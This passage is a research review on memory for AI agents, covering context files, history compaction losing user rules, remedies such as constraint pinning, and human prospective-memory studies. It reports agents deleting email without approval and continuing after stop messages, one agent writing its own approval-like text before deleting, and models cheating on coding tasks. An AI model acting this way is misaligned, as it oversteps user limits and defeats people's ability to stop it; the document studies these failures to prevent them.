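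For a handful of rules, a file that the scaffold always loads is probably the better choice, since the agent doesn't have to search for it. For millions of tokens of history, having a coding agent search the complete files can be worth the wait, but a service that must reply in a second needs a retrieval store. For facts that change, a store that dates each entry is often better.

### Does memory improve the work itself?

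An agent can answer questions about its history and still do no better at its tasks. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGYM*, therefore ran the same model on the same tasks with and without a memory module, so that any difference in success couldn't come from a smarter model. In the main comparisons, the module condensed the agent's history once it passed 100 messages or 32,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate memory completely, because changing the history also changes what the agent does next.

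On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 42.8% of the problems with or without the module. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 44.0% to 43.0% with it, and GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest of the three, fell from 22.3% to 19.1%. On web tasks, Haiku 4.5 improved from 34.3% to 38.6% with a structured summary, but only to 35.0% with an ordinary one. In customer-service dialogues, an ordinary summary raised Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.0% to 58.7%.

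Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how hard it is to recover lost information. A programming agent can reopen a file, but a web page may not show which items the agent has already dealt with. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence from dialogues is weaker than the reported gain suggests. Haiku 4.5 without memory scored 57.6% in a second baseline, also on 288 dialogue tasks, and the two baselines differ by almost as much as that gain.

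The benefit was much clearer when MemGym made memory necessary. Its research questions required a chain of facts, and it replaced real names and numbers with invented ones. Before this replacement, leading models could score 0.70 to 0.85 out of 1 from their training alone. Afterwards, on chains of five or six steps, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.009 without memory, 0.425 with keyword search and 0.518 with A-MEM. A-MEM's lead here needs independent confirmation, because Wujiang Xu is the first author of both MemGym and the A-MEM paper, and A-MEM did poorly on AMA-Bench.

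### Do context files help coding agents?

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested the memory files that developers use most, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. They ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already written such files. The agents worked with no file, with a model-generated file, or, on the 138 tasks, with the developers' file.

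No type of file significantly raised the share of tasks that agents solved. Generated files lowered it by 0.5 percentage points on the first group and 2 on the second, and increased costs by 20% and 23%. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance, and increased costs by up to 19%. The project overviews in many of the files didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini sometimes wasted steps searching for a context file that was already in its context.

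The agents did follow the files' instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the added cost. The benchmark measured only whether code passed its tests, so following a project's conventions did not raise an agent's score. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting these files to instructions that the agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project.

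Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. The experiment had at most 17 tasks per agent, so it would have missed even a 30-point effect nearly half the time. Khatri also examined the near misses, which are more informative than the pass rates. The agents had usually made a design or programming mistake that no fact about the project would have prevented.

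One file did change how an agent worked. It included a warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt with the warning and 3.7 times without it. This is a small exploratory result, but it shows how a note can save time without changing the final score.

Anthropic reports a much larger benefit from its own tools. At a 2025 conference run by AI Engineer, a company speaker said that combining the memory tool with context editing, which clears old tool results from the context, improved performance on internal evaluations by 39%. It's unclear how much the notes contributed, because the figure covers both features and context editing might help even without notes.

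### How current are the results?

All of these tests used models well behind the best ones now available. AMA-Bench and MemGym mainly used models from 2025, and the newest model in any of the tests, GPT-5.5, was already available in July 2026. By December, the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The absolute scores are therefore probably too low for today's best agents, but the comparisons between designs may hold up better. When Zhou and colleagues changed the model that wrote the answers, the scores moved but the ranking of memory systems stayed largely the same. In AMA-Bench, moving from an 8-billion-parameter model to a 32-billion-parameter one added only about 4 points on average, while the choice of memory system could change the score by up to 45. Still, a frontier model may not need the same help, since it can search better and read more of the original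 record.

### From recalling to acting

Better recall tends to accompany better task performance. Zhao and colleagues tested the same Qwen3-32B agent with six memory set-ups and measured how well it answered questions and how well it succeeded at tasks. The correlation between the two was 0.96 in a text adventure and 0.98 in database work, on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

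Recall can correlate strongly with task success and still have only a modest effect on it. In the database tasks, the share of questions answered correctly ranged from 12.9% with Mem0 to 57.4% with AMA-Agent, but task success rose only from 15.6% to 26.2%. Better recall wasn't enough because the agent also had to write correct queries. With only six set-ups, the correlation is little help in predicting whether an agent will use any particular fact.

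The tests also make it much easier for the agent to know when to check its notes, because each question comes when the answer is needed and names the subject to search for. A request to tidy the promotions folder, by contrast, doesn't mention the email ban, so the agent has to think of looking for it.

The instruction about uv was easier to apply because it was already in the context and installing a package was an obvious occasion to use it. To follow a ban on deletion, an agent has to refrain from an action that the current request seems to call for.

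## What happens to instructions when an agent's history is summarised?

Rules that a user gives in conversation are especially likely to be lost when the scaffold summarises the agent's history. In experiments from 2026, summaries usually kept enough for an agent to continue its task but often left out what the user had told it not to do. Agents then broke the missing rules in tests that gave them a clear opportunity, although the effect on ordinary work is less certain. Storing rules outside the summary prevented most of these failures.

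### How compaction works

When an agent's history reaches a length threshold, compaction starts: a model summarises the history, and the agent continues from the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version that Anthropic runs for developers. AWS's *Compaction* gives a default threshold of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000 on Amazon's cloud service. Developers can supply their own summary prompt there, but it entirely replaces the default. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version that runs on demand, which suits applications that can't pause while a model writes a summary.

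The summarisation prompt specifies what the model should keep. Anthropic's default prompt, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, covers anything that would help the agent continue, such as the state of the task, the next steps and lessons learned, but it doesn't mention rules. The prompt in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, does have a section for constraints and preferences.

Summaries are far shorter than the histories they replace. When Wang and colleagues compacted histories of about 100,000 tokens, the models' summaries averaged roughly 350 to 860 tokens, depending on the model, the prompt and the type of history. Histories a tenth as long produced summaries of nearly the same length, so the summary of a long session has much less room for each detail.

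A scaffold could avoid some of this loss by going back to the full history for every request, but that would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* estimates that using Claude Fable 5 to condense 800,000 tokens into 100,000 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Scaffolds therefore build each new summary from the previous one. If one summary omits a rule, later summaries will omit it too, unless the user or the agent repeats it or the scaffold reloads it from a file.

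After compaction, Claude Code automatically reloads most of the content from the start of a session and re-reads up to five files, according to Anthropic. Morph's *CLAUDE.md Examples (2026)*, a software vendor's guide, says that the CLAUDE.md file in the project's top folder is reloaded from disk, while those in lower folders return when Claude next reads a file there. Rules tied to file patterns are also not reloaded until Claude reads a matching file, according to claudefa.st, a website with guides to Claude Code. An email ban in the top-level file would therefore return word for word, but a ban typed only into the chat would depend on what the summary kept.

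### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an incident entry with AI-generated text, reports hundreds of deleted emails.

Yue described the incident in posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until told to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. But the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and Yue said the agent lost the original instruction in the process.

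Yue's screenshots show three messages telling the agent to stop, sent between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., while the agent kept running commands. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after these messages. A single incident also can't show whether the agent would have waited if the summary had kept the original instruction.

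### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and OpenClaw's summary prompt. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens) and set compaction to happen at 100,000 tokens. The user asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a working delete command and no separate approval step. After compaction, a script sent messages such as "Keep going", none of which authorised any deletion.

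The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30 of them. In one of these, the summary described the request for suggestions as a task to delete promotional and spam emails. When the user sent a message to continue, the agent treated it as a reason to delete and removed ten emails.

The agent deleted email in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lost it (37%). These percentages are less precise than they look, because the 100 sessions branched from only 20 summaries, each of which Wang and colleagues continued five times with a different phrase each time. Still, the difference is large, and most summaries lost the rule even though the prompt included a specific instruction to keep constraints.

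In another 100 sessions, the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted email without approval in 13 of them.

### How often summaries lose rules

Wang and colleagues built a test suite called CONPACT to measure the problem more widely. They wrote 15 standing constraints, including bans on sending email and preferences for metric units, and inserted them one at a time into the first user message of a long history. The histories came from ordinary chats, agents using tools, and agents doing online research. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still stated the constraint. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's on all 50 summaries in a blind check.

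On average, only 17% of the rules survived across eight set-ups. Two of these don't ask a model for a summary. One keeps the last five turns and the other deletes less informative words, and both lost practically every rule. Without them, the average is about 23%. The best set-up, GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's prompt, kept 98% of the rules in research histories but only 7% in ordinary chats.

A rule's position strongly affected whether it survived summarisation. On histories of agents using tools, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. This is unfortunate because people often set out their ground rules at the start. Calling a rule important or repeating it helped somewhat, but the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 mentions.

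### What agents do once a rule is gone

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, used a benchmark called ConstraintRot to test whether agents still follow a rule after their history is compacted. In each episode, an agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. It does harmless work until the scaffold compacts its history, then gets a request that would break the rule. A program checks whether the agent's action broke the rule, for example by looking at the recipient's address. Chen ran 1,323 episodes with seven models. Some episodes included attackers, and some included a remedy.

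No model broke the rule when it was in view. After ordinary compaction, the models broke it 30% of the time, compared with 47% when they had never received it. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

Agents broke the rule in 0% of episodes where it survived in the summary and 38% where it didn't. These figures include episodes in which an attacker tried to make the summary drop the rule. But when Chen had three models judge 81 compaction episodes by majority vote, the rates were almost the same, at 0% and 40%.

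Chen also edited summaries by hand. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and 0% of the time after Chen restored the rule to the same summary. This is good evidence that the omission caused the violations. GLM-5.1 also followed the rule when given an unsummarised history of 5,900 tokens. Chen takes this to rule out an effect of length, but the history was too short to rule one out in sessions twenty times as long.

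Chen then had three models continue from one another's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time with its own summaries but 53% with DeepSeek's, so its low rate depended on how it wrote summaries. Chen concludes that the summariser drives the failure, not the agent. This slightly overstates the result, because the agent also made a difference. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate ranged from 33% for Claude to 93% for DeepSeek. These figures are rough, since each combination had only 15 episodes.

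Where the rule was stored also mattered. In a test with three models, compaction added no violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the scaffold preserved. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was an instruction from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. A memory entry therefore offered little more protection than a user message if the scaffold summarised both.

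Compaction raised violations by 50 points for organisational rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails only in English. It raised them by only 6 points for safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, because models often refuse such requests without any instruction. Training can't teach a model a particular user's rule in the same way. A model won't generally refuse to delete old newsletters, so its compliance with a ban on deleting them without confirmation depends heavily on the note.

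These rates also depend on how much the scaffold compresses the history. As Chen cut the summary's length limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. In another test, the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds of compaction.

### Why task scores don't reveal the loss

Salle and colleagues studied much longer jobs, including replicating machine-learning papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored 0.38 out of 1 on paper replication at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

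Meanwhile, the summaries increasingly left out the programming task's three rules against cheating. By the tenth summary, almost two were missing on average. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never omitted all three at once. GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 and omitted all three in 80% of its summaries. Here too, the models had explicit instructions in the prompt to include constraints that should persist.

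The scores stayed steady because agents could recover their progress from files, whereas the rules were only in the context. Salle and colleagues tried saving the complete history to a file before each compaction, and each summary included the file's location. This didn't improve scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on paper replication fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether the file helped agents recover lost rules, but an agent would have little reason to search for a rule it no longer knows about.

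However, Salle and colleagues found only weak evidence that lost rules led to more violations. In the programming task, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. In real coding sessions, agents violated 29% of the dropped instructions that became relevant again and 19% of the preserved ones. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it broke a rule before the first compaction, so compaction can't have caused those violations.

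These results are compatible with Chen's. Every ConstraintRot episode ends with a request that would break the rule, whereas half of the dropped instructions in the real sessions never became relevant again. Chen's 38% therefore estimates how often agents misbehave when a request would break the rule, not how often they misbehave in an average session. If the action is irreversible, such as deleting an inbox, one such request may be enough to cause lasting harm.

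### Why real sessions kept more rules

The summaries in those real sessions kept 81% of users' constraints, compared with 17% in CONPACT. The two figures are compatible because the studies counted different things.

Many of the constraints in the real sessions described the product, including the largest group (36%), which specified features to build. Summaries lost only 6% of these feature requirements, without which an agent can hardly continue the work. The rules in CONPACT, such as a request for bullet points, had little to do with the surrounding conversation, so there was less reason to keep them in a summary focused on the task. Its chat histories were also especially disjointed, because Wang and colleagues made each one by joining an average of 128 separate conversations.

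CONPACT also put each rule in the first user message, where summaries lost rules most often. In real sessions, users can add instructions at any point, including shortly before compaction. Salle and colleagues counted a constraint as preserved if the summary clearly implied it, whereas Wang and colleagues required the summary to state it as an instruction.

The remaining difference probably comes from the models. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software problem reports, paired with the agents' work on those problems. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of them, so using natural instructions didn't remove the difference. These compactors were mostly small or mid-sized open-weight models, while the real sessions came from Claude Code. GPT-5.4-mini's 98% on research histories shows that a more capable model can do far better when the history is coherent.

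However, the overall retention rate of 81% is too optimistic for an instruction like a ban on deleting email. Summaries in the real sessions lost 37% of the instructions about what not to do or touch, and 36% of those about how to work. With a different judging model, the measured overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%.

### What a summary of limited size can hold

Better models may lose fewer rules, but no summariser can keep everything. *Context Compaction Theory* proves this by comparing compaction with a message between two people: Alice, who represents the summariser, and Bob, who represents the model that later reads the summary. Alice has the whole history and sends Bob a single message of limited length. Bob must then use only that message to answer a question Alice hasn't seen.

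Any method of writing and reading summaries is also a strategy for Alice and Bob, and vice versa, with the same errors. The shortest summary needed to answer a given set of questions within a given error rate is therefore as long as the shortest message Alice would need to send Bob to do the same. Computer scientists call this length one-way communication complexity and have calculated it for many kinds of question.

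A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose that each of *n* possible instructions may or may not be in force, and the agent must know exactly which ones are. There are 2ⁿ combinations. A message of *B* bits can take only 2ᴮ forms, and if two combinations produce the same message, Bob can't tell them apart. Alice therefore needs

2ᴮ ≥ 2ⁿ, so B ≥ n.

The paper also proves that writing a new summary can take less space than selecting entries from the history. Suppose there are *n* possible entries and each takes log₂ *n* bits to store. A new summary can record which ones are present in *n* bits, one for each possible entry. A method that can only keep or drop the original entries needs *n* log₂ *n* bits. With 1,024 possible entries, the summary takes 1,024 bits and the selection takes 10,240.

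In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 summarised a list of 15,000 web addresses, knowing that it would later have to say whether particular addresses were on the list. It wrote a general description of the list, and its answers were wrong 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the time in three runs, no better than guessing. With the full list in context, it was wrong only 2% of the time. Each summary held about 14,000 bits, slightly less than one bit per address, so even a perfect method would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for this kind of question, would have been wrong about a third of the time.

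The theory applies to a single compaction. Further rounds can only lose more information, but how quickly the errors grow is an open problem.

These limits don't explain the loss of a ban on deleting email, however. "Do not delete any email until I confirm" is eight words long and fits even in a 350-token summary. The summariser drops such a rule because it gives other material priority, so it may be better not to let the summariser choose whether to keep it.

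### Keeping rules outside the summary

The simplest remedy is a firmer prompt. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint with its conditions and details. On the chat histories, this raised the share of rules that survived from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3, but most rules were still lost.

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, stores each rule separately and restores it word for word after every compaction. It reduced violations from 30% to 0% across all seven models and added about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. In a test of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, agents with pinned rules completed 99%, compared with 90% for agents with the rule in their ordinary context. But someone or something must first identify the rule and write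 it as a clear sentence, so pinning can't protect a constraint that the user only implied.

Wang and colleagues automated that step with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which checks each user message as it arrives for instructions that would still apply if the user raised an unrelated subject several turns later. The model writes each such instruction as one sentence in a register, along with a short quotation from the user, and the scaffold attaches the register to every summary. The register kept 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the type of history. When the main model had to choose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it, it chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% with the summary alone and the 50% expected from guessing.

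The extractor was weakest on rules about actions, the category that includes the email ban, and missed about 12% of them. It also has no step for removing rules. If the user later writes "go ahead and delete the newsletters", the extractor may treat this as an instruction for the current task and leave the ban unchanged. Pinning has the same problem. Protecting a rule from accidental loss is fairly easy, but the scaffold also has to let the user change it.

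### Why restating a rule doesn't always work

Putting the rule back eliminated violations in Chen's experiment, but in the inbox experiment the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. Chen didn't test gpt-oss-120b, but a weaker model doesn't seem to explain the difference. Wang and colleagues also gave gpt-oss-120b single requests to carry out with tools, and it followed the rule 99.7% of the time when the rule came after the summary and immediately before the request, so it could follow a restated rule in the short term.

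The inbox agent had to keep following its instruction for much longer. An episode of ConstraintRot ends with one request and one action, while the inbox agent worked through hundreds of emails and could delete something at any point. If it had 100 independent chances to delete something (an invented number), an error rate of 0.14% per chance would lead to at least one deletion in 13% of sessions.

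The rule also became more distant as the session continued. Wang and colleagues stated it once, in the first message after compaction, and the agent could then read tens of thousands of tokens of email. A rule can lose much of its influence even without compaction. In a separate test with two possible answers, gpt-oss-120b chose the answer the rule required only 65% of the time when the rule was at the start of a full 100,000-token agent history, compared with 46% when the history contained no rule.

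The content of the rule mattered too. An agent can check whether a purchase exceeds $100 by looking at the price. To follow "don't act until I tell you to", it must decide whether the user has given permission, and a script that keeps writing "Keep going" makes this harder. In one failed session, the agent itself wrote a statement that resembled approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete command at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails.

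Repeating the rule before every batch of emails would help separate these explanations. If the deletions stopped, distance would be the main problem. If the agent kept inventing permission even just after the rule was repeated, a note wouldn't be enough, and the user would need a hook that blocks deletion.

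## What does psychology know about notes and remembering to act?

People remember to act far more often when they have reminders, particularly ones they can't help seeing when the action is due. In one set of laboratory experiments, participants forgot roughly 45% of their intentions when they relied on memory and roughly 5% when they used reminders. A diary or a list is probably less dependable, because its owner has to remember to look at it. People also rarely notice when someone has altered their notes, so a record can mislead them even when they consult it.

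### Remembering without being asked

Diary studies suggest that 50–70% of everyday memory failures are failures to remember an intention (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022, *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*). These failures are awkward to study because asking people what they meant to do reminds them. Einstein and McDaniel (1990), in *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory*, solved this by placing the intention inside another task. They told young and older adults to press a key whenever a particular word appeared, as Maylor et al. (2002) describe, and some time later gave them lists of words to recall.

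The older adults did worse on tests of retrospective memory but pressed the key about as reliably as the young ones. This suggested that remembering to act was a separate ability, but later evidence is less clear. Gilbert and colleagues note that many experiments have since found that this ability declines with age. Fish, Wilson and Manly (2010), in *The assessment and rehabilitation of prospective memory problems*, knew of no convincing case of a patient who had lost only prospective memory.

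Pressing a key when a certain word appears is an event-based task. In *Aging and Prospective Memory* (1995), Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues also used a time-based task, in which people had to do something every ten minutes. They presumed that this would depend more on people's own initiative, since no event marks the end of the ten minutes. In an activity-based task, people have to do something after finishing another activity, such as taking medication after breakfast.

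### From intention to action

Acting on an intention has four phases. Someone whose phone is running low forms the intention to charge it when they find a charger. They have to retain this intention while they work, initiate it by thinking of it again when they see a charger, and execute it by plugging in the phone. Fish and colleagues describe one more step, from an account by the psychologist Judith Ellis, in which the person registers that the intention is complete. Someone who skips this step after taking a pill may take a second one.

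People can fail at a late stage even when their memory of the intention is intact. Fish and colleagues describe a person who thinks "I must take my memory stick out of the computer" and loses the thought in the short time the computer takes to shut down. In the Six Elements Test, a clinical test, people have ten minutes to work on six tasks, with no signal to switch between them. Those who fail typically become absorbed in one task, though they can still say that the goal was to switch.

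Both memory and attention seem to matter for remembering to act. In a group of people with brain injuries, scores for recalling a story and for switching between rules each accounted for between 15% and 27% of the variation in prospective memory. Fish and colleagues conclude that people with poor memory tend to forget what they intended to do, while people with adequate memory fail mainly because of limits on attention.

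### Does remembering to act always take attention?

The psychologist Rebekah Smith argues that people who are waiting for a cue always use some of their limited attention to prepare for it, which leaves less for whatever else they are doing. In McDaniel and Einstein's multiprocess theory, people can monitor their surroundings for the cue, but the cue can also bring the intention to mind without monitoring, as when the sight of a grocery store reminds a driver to buy milk.

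Researchers usually test these theories by measuring whether an intention slows people down on their main task. Several experiments found that it did, even when the cue never appeared, which supports Smith. But *Prior experience with target encounter affects attention allocation and prospective memory performance* lists conditions in which people remember to act without slowing down. This can happen when the cue stands out, is closely related to the main task, or is something that task already directs attention to. For instance, someone judging the meaning of words will readily notice the word "lorry" but could easily miss a word containing a certain syllable.

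McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues (2015), in *Dual pathways to prospective remembering*, argue that laboratory experiments exaggerate the role of monitoring, because participants know the experimenter is interested in the intention and so keep watching for the cue. But the second route, being reminded by the cue, still uses some mental capacity. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* describes two experiments that encouraged people to rely on this route. A moderately demanding extra task did no detectable harm to their prospective memory, but having to generate random numbers disrupted it.

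Koslov, Bulls and Lewis-Peacock (2022) point out in *Distinct monitoring strategies underlie costs and performance in prospective memory* that slower responses are also only indirect evidence of monitoring, and they tracked eye movements to measure it more directly. An experiment that finds no slowing therefore can't prove that people used no attention. The evidence still supports the weaker claim that people need much less vigilance when the cue is conspicuous and appears in the course of what they are already doing, and that claim is enough for anyone designing a reminder.

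### Virtual Week

Virtual Week, a computerised board game by Rendell and Craik, is closer to an ordinary day than a laboratory task with one key and one word. A player rolls a die to move around the board, and each circuit represents one waking day. In the version that *Prospective memory impairments in heavy social drinkers* describes, each square adds seven and a half minutes to a virtual clock. Ten of the squares bring up a card about an activity such as breakfast, and the player has to choose, for example, what to eat. These choices keep the player busy until it is time to act on an intention.

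*A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* describes a version of the game with ten tasks a day, such as taking medication or calling a friend. Six recur every day and four are new. Some are due when an event happens, others are due at a time on the virtual clock, and two depend on a separate timer that shows how much real time has passed. To carry out a task, the player clicks a button and picks the task from a list. The list helps players recall what the task was, so the game mainly tests whether they act at the right time.

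The scores are fairly consistent. *Prospective memory and chronic heart failure* cites reliability estimates of 0.90 for people with schizophrenia, 0.89 for people with Parkinson's disease and 0.81 for a comparison group, where 1 is perfect consistency. But consistent scores could still be a poor guide to everyday life, where people can write things down. Gilbert and colleagues note that Virtual Week and the other standard tests don't allow reminders.

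### If-then plans

People can make a cue more effective without any device by deciding in advance what they will do when it occurs. An implementation intention is a plan of the form "when X happens, I will do Y". "I want to prepare for the exam" is only a goal, while "when I finish dinner, I will answer three practice questions" specifies an occasion and an action. The plan is supposed to make the occasion easier to notice and link it more strongly to the action, so that an ordinary event serves as a reminder.

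Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65. Here *d* is the difference between the average results of people with and without a plan, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. If both groups' results follow bell curves of the same width, a *d* of 0.65 means that the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one, compared with 50% if plans had no effect.

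A much larger analysis in 2024, by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, covered 642 tests and found a smaller effect. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* gives the overall average as 0.36 and the average for changes in behaviour as 0.27. Positive results are more likely to be published, and estimates that correct for this bias vary by method. One method lowered the overall average only to 0.35, but another lowered it to 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.22. On the same assumptions as before, 0.15 would put the average planner ahead of only about 56% of people without a plan. If-then plans probably help, but much less than the 2006 figure suggested.

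Two field experiments show how much the benefit can vary. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, Nickerson and Rogers studied 287,228 registered Democrats, some of whom were assigned a call asking when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned these calls and 42.9% among those assigned no call. Many people assigned these calls never answered, and the calls raised turnout by an estimated 4.1 percentage points among those who did.

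Sheeran and Orbell found a much larger difference among 114 women at a medical practice in rural England. They asked some of the women to specify when, where and how they would make an appointment for cervical screening. Within three months, 92% of these women had attended, compared with 69% of the others. But the women were already highly motivated, and only half of those who received a questionnaire had returned it.

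The wording of a plan also matters. "If I have time, then I will study" has the right form, but the person still has to decide whether they have time. A plan works better if its condition is an event the person will recognise without thinking.

### When people set reminders

Psychologists call it intention offloading when people leave a cue in their surroundings to remind them to do something later. Gilbert (2014), in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, studied it in four online experiments with 1,196 participants. Each participant had to drag ten numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order. At the start, they might be told to drag number 3 to the top instead. They could keep this in mind, or they could immediately move circle 3 next to the top edge, where its position would remind them when its turn came.

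Participants set more reminders when they had three instructions to remember instead of one, and when arithmetic questions interrupted them. People who had to rely on memory did worse in both cases, so participants were setting reminders where they needed them. The delays lasted only seconds, but performance on the task correlated weakly with whether people remembered to visit a web page for small payments over the following week.

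Reminders take time to set, so it isn't always worth setting one. A later version of the task made this trade-off explicit by paying 10 points for each instruction a participant carried out from memory and fewer points for each one carried out with a reminder. Someone who remembers 55% of the instructions unaided will earn an average of

0.55 × 10 = 5.5 points

for each one. If reminders make that person's performance perfect, they should use a reminder whenever it pays more than 5.5 points and rely on memory when it pays less. Gilbert and colleagues report that participants consistently used reminders more often than would have earned them the most points.

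People tend to use too many reminders, partly because they underestimate their memory. In one experiment, less confident participants set more reminders even though their confidence had no relation to how well they remembered. Low confidence can't be the whole explanation, because participants whom the researchers had made overconfident still used too many reminders. Paying people for good performance reduced the excess, which suggests that they were also avoiding mental effort.

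In one comparison, by contrast, adults aged 65 to 84 overestimated how well they would do without reminders. They set slightly more reminders than younger adults, but not enough to make up for their weaker memory. The people who most need reminders may therefore fail to set them.

The 45% and 5% forgetting rates come from this line of research and show how well a reminder can work under favourable conditions. A participant can't reach for circle 3 without seeing where it is, so the reminder is unavoidable when it is needed, unlike a note in a closed diary.

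### When the reminders disappear

People who rely on reminders can be worse off if they lose them. Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert (2023), in *Value-based routing of delayed intentions into brain-based versus external memory stores*, varied how much each intention was worth. Participants mostly set reminders for the high-value intentions, and this improved their performance on the low-value ones too, apparently because it freed memory for them. When the researchers took the reminders away, participants, who had relied on them for the high-value intentions, remembered the low-value ones better.

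In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) found a similar trade-off when 172 people copied patterns. When the researchers made external information harder to rely on, participants used it less and did worse at the copying task, but they did better on an unexpected memory test afterwards. Reminders are still worth using, since the benefit is large and most reminders don't vanish. But people who also remember what they wrote have some protection if they lose the note, and the habit of writing things down weakens that memory.

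### Secretly altered lists

A weaker memory of the original also makes it harder to notice that a note has changed. *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments on this, with 72, 40 and 120 participants. Participants heard lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed them into a computer file. They then counted backwards in sevens for 30 seconds while the file was out of view. When it came back, they used it to report which words they had heard. On the fourth and final list, the researchers secretly added a word to the file during the counting.

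In the first experiment, all 72 participants wrote down the extra word, though 19 of them reported 0% confidence that they had heard it. Average confidence was 79% when the word was in the middle of the list and 46% when it came first, compared with 89% for words they had really heard. The researchers then told participants that they might have added a word and asked them to pick it out. Only 28% could when it was in the middle, and 53% when it came first. Guessing would have succeeded about 5% of the time.

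Participants may have copied the word only because they thought they were supposed to copy the whole file. In the third experiment, they therefore judged each word separately. With the file available, about 78% said they had heard the inserted word. In a later test without the file, they said this of only 4% of words that were entirely new. They usually rejected a word they hadn't heard, but not when it appeared in their own notes.

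The false entry could also become a false memory. In the second experiment, participants later took a surprise test without the file, and 60% said the inserted word had been on the final list. They said the same of 66% of the words that were actually on it. The difference was clearer in the third experiment, where about half accepted the inserted word, compared with 70% for the real ones.

Participants had little reason to be suspicious. The file had been correct three times, an error would have had no consequences for them, and an extra word didn't stand out in a list of unrelated words. People might look harder at an unexpected entry that told them to do something expensive. On the other hand, the participants had typed the list less than a minute earlier. Risko and colleagues expect people to be more vulnerable after days or months, which is plausible because they would remember less of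 what they wrote, but the experiments didn't test longer delays.

### Records and prompts

Participants in the word-list experiments didn't have to remember to open the file, because the researchers gave it back and asked for the words. Such a file is a record that preserves information, but outside the laboratory its owner has to remember to consult it. A prompt reaches the person when the action is due, so it also helps them start it.

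NeuroPage sends reminders to people with memory or planning problems. Someone else enters the reminders in advance, and the system sends each one to the person's pager at the scheduled time. A randomised trial tested the system with 143 people. *A randomised control trial to evaluate a paging system* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 2005) reports separately on the 63 who had traumatic brain injuries. Each person chose everyday tasks they needed help remembering. One group had pagers for seven weeks while the other waited, and then the groups swapped.

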